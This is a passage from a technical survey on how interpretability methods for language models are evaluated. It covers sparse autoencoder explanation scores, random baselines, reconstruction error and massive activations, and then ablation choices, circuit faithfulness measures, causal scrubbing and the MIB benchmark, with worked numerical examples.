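Reporting a random network's score next to the trained network's would prevent the most obvious mistake, which is crediting training with the whole score. But if the trained network averages 0.82 and the random one 0.78, the difference of 0.04 doesn't measure learning either. Suppose training replaces a thousand single-word features with a thousand features for broader concepts that are just as easy to explain. The average stays the same, although the network has learned a great deal. A single-word feature may also be part of a learned computation even if a random network has the same feature, because a trained network still needs information about the current word.

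How much of a score seems to be due to training also depends on which random baseline the researcher chooses. On several measures of SAE quality, networks whose random weights matched the trained weights in mean and variance scored closer to the trained network than the model did before training.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their best-known result is that a partly random SAE had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one of the same design. Each feature's direction in the partly random SAE starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction.

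This restriction still leaves the features plenty of room to learn. A direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The part of the SAE that computes the features' strengths can also train freely.

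SAEs with completely fixed random parts did worse. When the part that decides when each feature is active was random, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. In another SAE design, SAEs with either part fixed explained 58 to 60 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent after full training. Still, 30 percent of features scoring above 0.7 is a lot when their activity comes from random projections, which shows again that a trained dictionary's score needs a baseline.

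### Does the network use what the explanation describes?

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores also don't measure whether the rest of the network uses a feature, and comparing them with a random baseline doesn't fix this. The scores depend on the feature's activity in one layer, which depends only on the text and the weights up to that layer. Replacing all the later weights with random numbers would leave the feature's score unchanged, even though the network could no longer use the feature for anything sensible.

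Testing whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is an early example that examined OpenAI's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. It first checked 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64 percent of the texts that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and only half of the texts that activated the neuron fitted the explanation.

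Huang and colleagues then ran causal tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, each time replacing the values of the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations for the concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Suppose some neurons are explained as "years". The researchers run the prompt again, but set those neurons to the values they have in "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001.

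On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer as intended no more often than replacing the same number of random neurons, though neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity was high on the relevant words and low on other words in the prompts had much stronger effects than those chosen by their explanations. So the neurons' activity contained useful information about their causal role, much of which the explanations left out. Changing a single neuron was not enough on any task tested. These results may not carry over to SAE features.

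For SAE features, the closest evidence concerns a different kind of score. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when the behaviour occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. In its simplest example, an activation has two entries that are equal on every natural text, and the later layers read only the second. The first entry therefore predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More natural text wouldn't reveal this, because the two entries would still be equal.

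Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which it never varies on natural texts, records of activations and outputs are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative. The proof assumes that nothing is known about the later layers beyond their output on those texts. But a researcher who has the weights does know more, and can estimate the effect from the gradient:

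effect ≈ average of Δ · ∇F

where Δ is the change to the activation and ∇F says how fast the output F changes in each direction. This takes one backward pass through the network for each prompt.

The team compared the two approaches on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient had predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions based on how the feature's activity varied with the output were right in only 17 to 35 percent. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

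The comparison is somewhat unfair to the activity-based predictions. These used only the last position in the prompt, so they predicted no effect for features that are active earlier. Guo and colleagues counted this as predicting the wrong direction. Gradients still predicted effects well when the researchers pushed a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, but failed for most features at five times that amount.

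### Do better-explained features work better?

A score might still be useful in practice if dictionaries with good explanations also did well at other tasks. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard test suite for SAEs, allows this comparison because it includes both an explanation score and other tests, such as recognising a text's language or topic from a few features, or changing one fact about a city while leaving others intact.

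Chanin (2026) examined the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that the average explanation score was quite stable when the same SAE was scored repeatedly. Five runs with different random draws averaged 0.839, and a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs would be unlikely to be chance. But when Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design, the score varied so much between training runs and between stages of training that this variation hid any difference between the variants.

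The suite's tests also agreed only partly about which SAEs were best. The rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs and 0.08 for the four close variants, perhaps because there was little real difference between the variants. Chanin also checked several of the tests on artificial activations whose true features were known, but not the explanation score, because these activations have no accompanying text to explain.

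Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked at one use directly. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's average explanation score with how well its features could steer the model's writing. To steer with a feature, they add its direction v to the activation:

x′ = x + α · m · v

Here m sets the scale, for example the feature's maximum activation, and α is the steering strength. A language model then rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

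score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank agreement between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the better explanations was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The agreement was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with hundreds of active features. So the explanation score carries some information about usefulness, but not much. The comparison was between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-explained feature steers better than a badly explained one in the same SAE.

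Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This raised the average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, though part of the gain must come from keeping whichever group of features steered best. The percentage gain had almost no relation to the SAE's explanation score (τ = −0.07). This doesn't show that explanation scores are unrelated to how well the selected features steer, because an SAE that steers well from the start has less room to improve. Wang and colleagues nevertheless take it as a sign that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering features.

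## How much of a network's activity lies outside the scored features?

Scoring and steering both start from the features in a dictionary. Activity that no feature captures gets no explanation or score, so it can't lower the average score, however much of it there is.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but a 34-million-feature SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them. If each of those features had a perfect explanation, the average score would be perfect despite the missing boroughs.

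Chanin built an extreme case using artificial activations that combine 16,384 known features. One test dictionary contains 4,096 of these features, with exactly the right directions and strengths, but is missing the other three quarters.

The average score can rise when a dictionary gets worse. In the earlier example, a dictionary rebuilds the activation (3.6, 4.4, 2.2) from two features, at strengths 5 and 2, with an error of about 4 percent. If the two features' explanations score 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.75. Deleting the second feature raises the average to 0.9 and the error to 14 percent.

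### Measuring the missing part

The usual measure of what a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared reconstruction error by the total variance of the activations:

FVU = Σ |x − x̂|² / Σ |x − x̄|²

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x, x̄ is the average activation, and both sums run over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0. A value of 1 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that a bad SAE can have an FVU above 1. The share of variance explained is 1 minus the FVU.

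Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, noticed that people use the same name for different calculations. SAEBench and the software library SAELens computed a ratio for each activation and then averaged them. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average activation and a squared error of 5, and another has a squared distance of 4 and a squared error of 2. The formula above gives 7/104, or 0.07, but the average of the two ratios is 0.28.

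The choice of calculation also matters in practice. Heimersheim sorted the activations of a small language model into 4,096 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. In one layer, the cluster centres explained 80 or 72 percent of the variance, depending on the calculation.

Recent papers still calculate explained variance differently, so comparing numbers across them is risky. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) averages the ratios, while *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a formula that ignores any constant offset in the error. *SharedSAE* (2026) measures the error after normalizing the activations, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) divides the explained variance by what a reference model achieves on the same task.

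Under a single definition, though, the FVU can be very stable across training runs, and few explanation scores are nearly as stable. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), eight training runs for one layer all had an FVU between 0.1128 and 0.1131.

A low FVU doesn't prove that activations are sums of a few features. Heimersheim assigned each activation to just one cluster, and the clusters still explained 72 to 87 percent of the variance. That is about as much as simple SAEs explained, though better SAEs explained over 90 percent.

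### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs find those easier to reconstruct. On 150,000 activations, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error ε(x) from the activation x, and they tested it on 97,000 others. This splits the error into two parts:

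ε(x) = B·x + n(x)

The linear error, B·x, is what the matrix can predict. The nonlinear error, n(x), is the rest.

The split matters because a missing feature should mostly end up in the linear error. Suppose the network represents Polish surnames along a direction v, but the dictionary has no feature for them. Whenever a Polish surname appears, the error contains a component along v. If the other features point nearly at right angles to v, that component is roughly the projection of x onto v, which is a linear function of x. The nonlinear error could come from mistakes in the SAE's feature strengths, or from structure in the activations that isn't a sparse sum of fixed directions.

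The matrix predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error at each token was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. So the unexplained activity isn't spread evenly over the text.

Engels and colleagues then compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active features per token. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of total variance. In the other layers they checked, that share seemed to fall somewhat. Allowing more active features also reduced the nonlinear error, but then each activation takes more features to describe.

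If these trends continue, larger dictionaries will find more of the missing features but won't eliminate the error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain at any dictionary size. This is an extrapolation, and a different kind of SAE might not follow it.

The two parts of the error seem to differ in kind, though not sharply. Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each half. The SAE trained on the linear error left about 54% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and the explanations of its features scored about five percentage points higher. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear error may well contain some missing features too.

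Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A better method for choosing the feature strengths, with the dictionary unchanged, reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear error, so a poor choice of strengths is probably not the main cause of that error. Features from SAEs on the preceding parts of the network predicted another 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error, so some of what one SAE misses may depend on features that another SAE has found.

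O'Neill and colleagues tried to recover missing features by using the whole dictionary for one subject, medicine. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models with about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from exams. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope, Google's general-purpose SAEs for the same models, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. One would expect this if much of a general SAE's linearly predictable error consists of features it had no room for.

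Their examples also show that a high score indicates little about coverage. In the medical SAE, a feature for infectious mononucleosis scored 1.00 and one for the hair cells of the ear scored 0.91. In Gemma Scope, a feature for the word "often" scored 0.98 and one for forms of "get" scored 0.99. The Gemma Scope features score about as well as the medical ones, but they help little in understanding how a model answers medical questions.

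O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features that a domain requires. This conclusion is too strong, because the nonlinear error remains and exam questions are more uniform than most text. Covering everything a language model can do would also take a great many domain-specific SAEs.

### When one direction hides the rest

The FVU can be badly misleading. In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous values in a few dimensions. These massive activations draw the network's attention steps to those tokens, and they can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. Because they are so large, a single direction, called the first principal component, accounts for most of the variance in the activations.

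Delisle and Tan examine the consequences in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They call the variance outside this main direction the content variance. If w is the main direction's share of the total variance, the FVU splits exactly:

FVU(total) = w · FVU(main direction) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. This leaves

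FVU(content) / FVU(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

In the middle layer of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 99.888 percent. Of every 100,000 units of variance, 99,888 lie along one direction, and the other 3,583 dimensions share the remaining 112. The SAEs miss 33.0 percent of those 112 units, or about 37. Dividing by 100,000 gives a total FVU of 0.00037, so the SAEs explain 99.96 percent of the total variance. The content error of 33.0 percent is about 890 times the total FVU.

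The effect varies greatly between models. These are four of the nine that Delisle and Tan measured:

| Model | Variance along main direction | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 30.6 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 31.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891.5 |

The SAEs for Qwen are the best of all nine by total FVU but the worst by content. The SAEs for Gemma 2 9B are the worst by total FVU.

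Processing the activations first can remove most of the problem. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the ratio is 10.9 on the original activations but 1.03 on the normalized ones that the SAE was designed for. For Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs, leaving out the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths lowers the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. The ratio is also close to 1 for the Gemma and Llama SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, so massive activations probably don't explain their results.

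Delisle and Tan also propose a fix they call bypass. They subtract the main direction from each activation, train the SAE on the rest, and then add the main direction back. For Qwen, this reduces the content FVU from 0.330 to 0.218. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features for the main direction, leaving about one for everything else. In the other models, bypass reduces the content error by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent. Even with bypass, the SAEs leave 11 to 28 percent of the content variance unexplained.

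The main direction passes through without a feature, and bypass doesn't explain it. It isn't noise, because fixing it at its average value raises Qwen's next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44. In GPT-2, replacing it with its average at each position in the text does almost no harm, so it carries little that is specific to the text. In Qwen, the same replacement still raises the loss to 4.44, so the main direction carries some text-specific information, and "content" isn't a perfect name for everything else.

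### Which features enter the average

Even within a dictionary, the average usually covers only some of the features. Many SAEs have dead features, which are never or almost never active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* counts a feature as dead if the SAE hasn't selected it for any of the last 10 million activations. Dead features have no active texts to test, so leaving them out is reasonable, but the dictionary is then smaller than its official size.

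A looser definition also removes rare features. Delisle and Tan count a feature as alive only if it is active on at least about one token in a thousand, which leaves 5,098 of the 14,336 features in one of their SAEs for Qwen. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* counts every feature that is active at least once. The two counts can differ widely because most SAE features are rare. Rare features may be easier or harder to explain than common ones, so an average over the common ones may not apply to the rest.

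Researchers also often score only a sample. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) has GPT-4o rate 100 features per SAE, all from an already filtered group, and calls the results indicative rather than definitive. Even a random sample, which represents the group it comes from, counts every feature equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the activations.

An average score over random features can hide low scores on the most important ones. For Qwen, Delisle and Tan scored 100 random live features and the 100 whose removal from the SAE's reconstruction raised the next-token loss most. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the random features averaged 0.79 and the most important ones 0.52. When they swapped the language model that wrote the explanations with the one that tested them, the averages were 0.76 and 0.59. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such gap.

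However, the important features in Qwen aren't necessarily important to the network. Many of them jointly rebuild the main direction, and their other parts cancel. Suppose the SAE has to rebuild (6, 0), where the first number is the main direction, using the features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both at strength 5. They contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4), which add up to (6, 0). Removing the second feature leaves (3, 4), so the second number is 4 instead of 0. The damage comes largely from breaking the cancellation, and another training run may rebuild the same direction from quite different features. With bypass, the 100 most important features for Qwen averaged 0.72, much closer to the average for random features.

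### Weighting scores by explained variance

An obvious repair is to weight each feature by how much it contributes, and to count the reconstruction error as unexplained. A simple version is

weighted score = (1 − FVU) × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

where sᵢ is the score of feature i, and wᵢ is its squared strength as a share of the total for all features, added up over many tokens.

In the example with strengths 5 and 2, the squares are 25 and 4, so the weights are 0.86 and 0.14. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the weighted average is 0.86. If squared length counts as variance, the dictionary explains 96 percent of it, so the weighted score is 0.83. Deleting the second feature now lowers the score to 0.77, whereas it raised the plain average from 0.75 to 0.9. The repair therefore fixes the most obvious fault, and it also gives dead features no weight.

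Features overlap, so their contributions don't add up. The squares 25 and 4 sum to 29, but the squared length of the reconstruction is 38.6. The other 9.6 comes from the overlap between the two features, and someone has to choose how to divide it between them. The scores also aren't shares of variance. A detection score of 0.9 doesn't mean the explanation accounts for 90 percent of the feature's activity, so the product can't be read as a percentage of the network explained.

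Massive activations make the weighted score almost useless for a model like Qwen. Nearly all the weight would go to the features that reconstruct the main direction. If everything else in the activation lost its features and explanations, the score could fall by only about 0.001. Removing the main direction first would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which directions to exclude.

Variance can also be a poor measure of what the network uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gurnee and collaborators on vectors that represent concepts in a language model. They split each vector into a part built from directions that strongly affect the model's output and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it for the same part of another concept's vector put the other concept among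 the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. The result comes from one company's unreleased models, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

Conversely, at one point in a network that Braun and collaborators studied, changing the activity along the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two. A plain average counts all 593, and a variance-weighted score gives them much of the weight. Weighting each feature by the effect of removing it would avoid this, but cancellation between features can exaggerate those effects, as it does in Qwen.

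A dictionary can explain much of the variance even when its directions are wrong. Shi and colleagues report a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial activations with 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions. Two SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but closely matched only three of the true directions. Another design found nearly all of them, but in a real network nobody has a list of true directions to check against.

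Weighting by variance also gives rare features almost no weight. A feature active on one token in a million adds very little to the total variance, so the score would barely change if the feature's explanation were wrong or the feature were missing. Yet that feature might be the one that matters for a claim about what a model will never do. A plain average gives it the same weight as any other feature, provided that the dictionary contains it and the sampling includes it.

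## What do the scores miss about how features work together?

Even a complete dictionary with a perfect explanation of every feature would not show what the network does with those features. Suppose two small networks process restaurant reviews. Both have a feature A that is active on praise and a feature B that is active on complaints, and on any given review each feature is equally strong in both networks. One network outputs A + B, which measures how opinionated the review is, while the other outputs A − B, which measures how favourable it is. If a review praises the food and complains about the service, with both features at strength 3, the first network outputs 6 and the second outputs 0.

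Detection, fuzzing, simulation and intruder scores depend only on the texts and on when the features are active, so they are identical for the two networks, as is the reconstruction error. The networks differ only in how they combine A and B, which no explanation of A or B alone would include.

Real dictionaries allow far more combinations. A dictionary of 32,768 features needs 32,768 explanations, but it contains about 537 million pairs of features. The two features in most pairs probably never affect each other in a way that matters, but a complete account still has to identify the pairs that do and explain how they interact.

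### How one feature affects another

The simplest connection runs directly from one feature to another in a later layer. With transcoders, its weight depends only on how much the two features' directions overlap. In superposition, most directions overlap a little, so most pairs of features have some connection. Many of these connections have no effect because the two features are never active on the same text.

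Ameisen and colleagues call this problem interference. In an 18-layer research model, they looked at a feature that makes the model name a game, and many of its strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. They then adjusted each weight V for how active the first feature is when the second one is active:

adjusted weight = V × E[a₁ · a₂] / E[a₂]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two features, and E is the average over many tokens. Many more of the top connections made sense after this adjustment. But if one feature suppresses another so completely that the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero, even though the connection has a large effect.

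A behaviour can depend on some features suppressing others. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for well-known people switch them off. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about the invented Michael Batkin, a researcher has to explain why the features for declining are inactive in Jordan's case. The texts on which those features are active don't show what switches them off.

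Attention adds another kind of interaction, because it depends on features at two positions in the text. Leaving out constants and reconstruction errors, the score that decides how strongly one position attends to an earlier one is

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(current position) · aⱼ(earlier position) · qᵢⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is a weight for each pair of features. With 32,768 features at each position, this sum has about 1.07 billion possible terms, and each of the many attention heads that work in parallel has its own set of weights.

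Suppose a model is given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicts "Sally". It can do this by finding an earlier position where the preceding word was "Aunt" and copying the word there. One feature might have the explanation "the current word is Aunt" and another "the previous word was Aunt". Both explanations could be perfect and still leave out the fact that the model matches the first feature at the current position with the second at the earlier one.

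### Removing parts one at a time

Researchers often look for important parts of a model by removing them one at a time, which can mislead them in two opposite ways. They measure the effect on the model's logits, the scores it gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. A common measure of performance is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit.

In the first column below, parts P and Q add 3 and −3 to this difference, and the rest of the network adds 2. In the second column, P and Q each carry a signal of 3, and the network uses the larger of the two signals.

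| Removed | Cancelling parts: 2 + P + Q | Redundant parts: 2 + max(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 |
| P | −1 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 5 |
| P and Q | 2 | 2 |

Removing one part at a time makes the cancelling pair look vital and the redundant pair look useless. Removing both parts of a pair at once gives the opposite result.

Real networks contain nearly redundant parts. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", partly because certain attention heads copy that name. If researchers remove one of these heads, a backup head starts copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing a head that adds 1 to the logit difference would then lower the difference by only 0.3, which understates the head's contribution.

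The direction of the experiment matters too. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one activation with its value from "The Louvre is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the model needed the original activation. The researcher can also put the Colosseum activation into the Louvre run. If the answer becomes Rome, that activation was enough to produce it.

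These two experiments can give different results. If the network needs two parts to answer correctly, corrupting either one makes the answer wrong, but restoring only one doesn't correct it. If either part is enough, restoring one corrects the answer, and corrupting only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn against treating the two experiments as symmetric.

### When is a circuit faithful?

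To avoid some of these problems, researchers test a whole circuit at once. Barez and colleagues define two measures for a circuit S and a measure of performance M:

necessity = 1 − M(model with S ablated) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(model with everything except S ablated) / M(whole model)

If the whole model has a logit difference of 4, ablating the circuit lowers it to 1, and the circuit alone achieves 3, then the circuit's necessity and sufficiency are both 0.75. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, and that few circuits are at once small, necessary and sufficient.

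A model with everything ablated may still favour the right answer, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, subtract this baseline:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every part ablated. If the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 1 in the example above, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67.

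Even a perfect faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Some attention heads consistently reduce the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Suppose the helpful parts of a model add 8 to this difference, the harmful parts subtract 4, and the baseline is 0. A circuit with half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones has a logit difference of 4, the same as the whole model, so its faithfulness is 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

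A faithful circuit may also contain parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits and found that two of them approximated the model about as well with 20 percent of their connections removed.

### Testing what the parts represent

Necessity and sufficiency measure whether a set of parts matters, but not whether anyone has described those parts correctly. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both questions together. A researcher states what each part represents and which parts it depends on. The method then swaps activations in every way that should not change the network's behavior if this account is right.

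Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the researcher's account, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. One round of the test goes like this:

1. Pick a random input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which D should mean "yes".
2. Pick another input for which D should also mean "yes", such as (8, 0, 4). Here the first number passes the check and the second fails.
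3. For A, pick an input whose first number also passes, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick one whose second number also fails, such as (2, 1, 5). For C, pick any input at all.
4. Apply the same rule inside A and B. The second and third numbers shouldn't matter to A, for example, so take them from a random input.
5. Compute D from these substituted activations, and check the network's final answer against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

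The researcher repeats this many times and compares the average loss with the original network's. If the account is correct, the loss should stay the same. Redwood Research rescales the result so that 100 percent is the original loss and 0 percent is the loss when the right answers are shuffled.

The team tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It had already found that some attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while another checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. An account that detailed how the network makes the first check scored 88 percent, one that detailed the second scored 84 percent, and one that detailed both scored 72 percent. A more detailed account permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

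The team also studied how a two-layer model continues repeated phrases, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. The textbook account, in which the model looks for an earlier copy of the current token, recovered only 35 percent of the performance. The team raised this to 86 percent by letting the model compare three tokens in a row and adding several other routes for information. Each half of the textbook account might have had a good explanation, but testing the connections showed how much was missing.

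A high score can still be misleading. If an account leaves out parts that suppress a behaviour, the behaviour may look better explained than it is. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

Redwood Research later moved away from this work. A few months after publication, one member of the team admitted in a comment to being confused about how to interpret the percentages. Buck Shlegeris, another member, later wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. The method has a better record on tiny models. In another comment, a researcher reported that published accounts of how small networks do modular arithmetic held up quite well.

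### How the kind of ablation changes the verdict

The results of all these tests depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Suppose a part outputs 9, 10 or 11 equally often, and the next part subtracts 10 to get −1, 0 or 1. Replacing the output with zero changes the result to −10, for an average squared error of 100.7. Replacing it with its mean gives an error of 0.67, and replacing it with its value from a random other input gives 1.33. The part carries the same information in every case, but it looks about 150 times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

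Redwood Research prefers values from other inputs because they keep the part's activity within its normal range while removing its relation to the current input. Li and Janson (2024) object in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that such values can insert false information. A part that should signal "Mary" might signal "John" instead, so the damage would come from both the false signal and the missing one.

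One proposal is to replace a part of the network with the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. Even a random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as random replacement. So most of the damage measured with the older methods didn't come from the loss of information.

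Optimal ablation isn't right for every purpose, because its constant is fitted to the task and so gives a circuit the most favourable test. A faithfulness score means little unless you know which kind of ablation was used, and scores from studies that ablate differently aren't comparable.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to make such comparisons fair. It standardizes the tasks, replacement inputs and measures for four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are the one with Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

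For each method of finding circuits, the benchmark computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. One of its two summary measures is the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the connections. Random circuits scored about 0.7. The best methods scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on arithmetic and the task with Mary and John, and 0.18 on the harder science questions.

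These figures look better than they are, because four fifths of the integral's weight goes to circuits with at least a fifth of all connections. If every circuit with up to 1 percent of the connections had zero faithfulness and every larger one on the list were perfect, the distance would still be only about 0.01. The measure ranks methods well enough, but a low value doesn't show that a small, readable circuit explains the behaviour.

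Measuring each connection's effect exactly wasn't always the best way to find circuits. On the task with Mary and John, it had a distance of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where a gradient-based approximation reached 0.01. Mueller and colleagues gave the exact method fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain the poor result. They also suspect that the effects of single connections don't predict what happens when several change together. But a method that considers many connections at once wasn't the best either, so interactions between connections can't be the whole explanation.

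The benchmark also tests whether a set of features represents a particular variable in the computation. Suppose a researcher thinks certain features record whether a sum carries a one from the units to the tens. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives those features the values they have for 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the researcher is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

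SAE features did rather badly on such tests. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the variable was the position of the right answer among the four choices of an easy science question. Interventions on SAE features had the predicted effect in 55 percent of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 69 percent for individual entries of the activation vector and 74 percent for directions trained for the purpose. The search could select any set of SAE features, so the problem isn't just that one feature is too small a unit. No method worked well for the carried 1 in addition, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable at all.

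Barez and colleagues describe a newer line of work that looks for a separate circuit for each prompt. Wu and Barez (2026) adapted one of the benchmark's leading methods to do this and found small, faithful circuits even for complex questions from users. They also proposed a faithfulness measure that always lies between 0 and 1. A circuit found for one prompt may not apply to another, so this approach makes single answers easier to explain but doesn't show how much of the network anyone understands.

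### Circuits in weight-sparse models

The most complete circuits come from models whose training makes them easy to read. One such circuit closes Python strings in language models that OpenAI trained with most weights at zero. It is both necessary and sufficient for that task, and it uses only two neurons, five entries of the residual stream and two small parts of an attention step, so a person can follow all of it.

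Another task was tracking a variable's type. When a program defines a variable named "current" as a set, one attention step copies the name to the place of the definition. A later step copies the type from there to the next use of "current". OpenAI's account of this circuit is only partial, but it predicts the model's behaviour.

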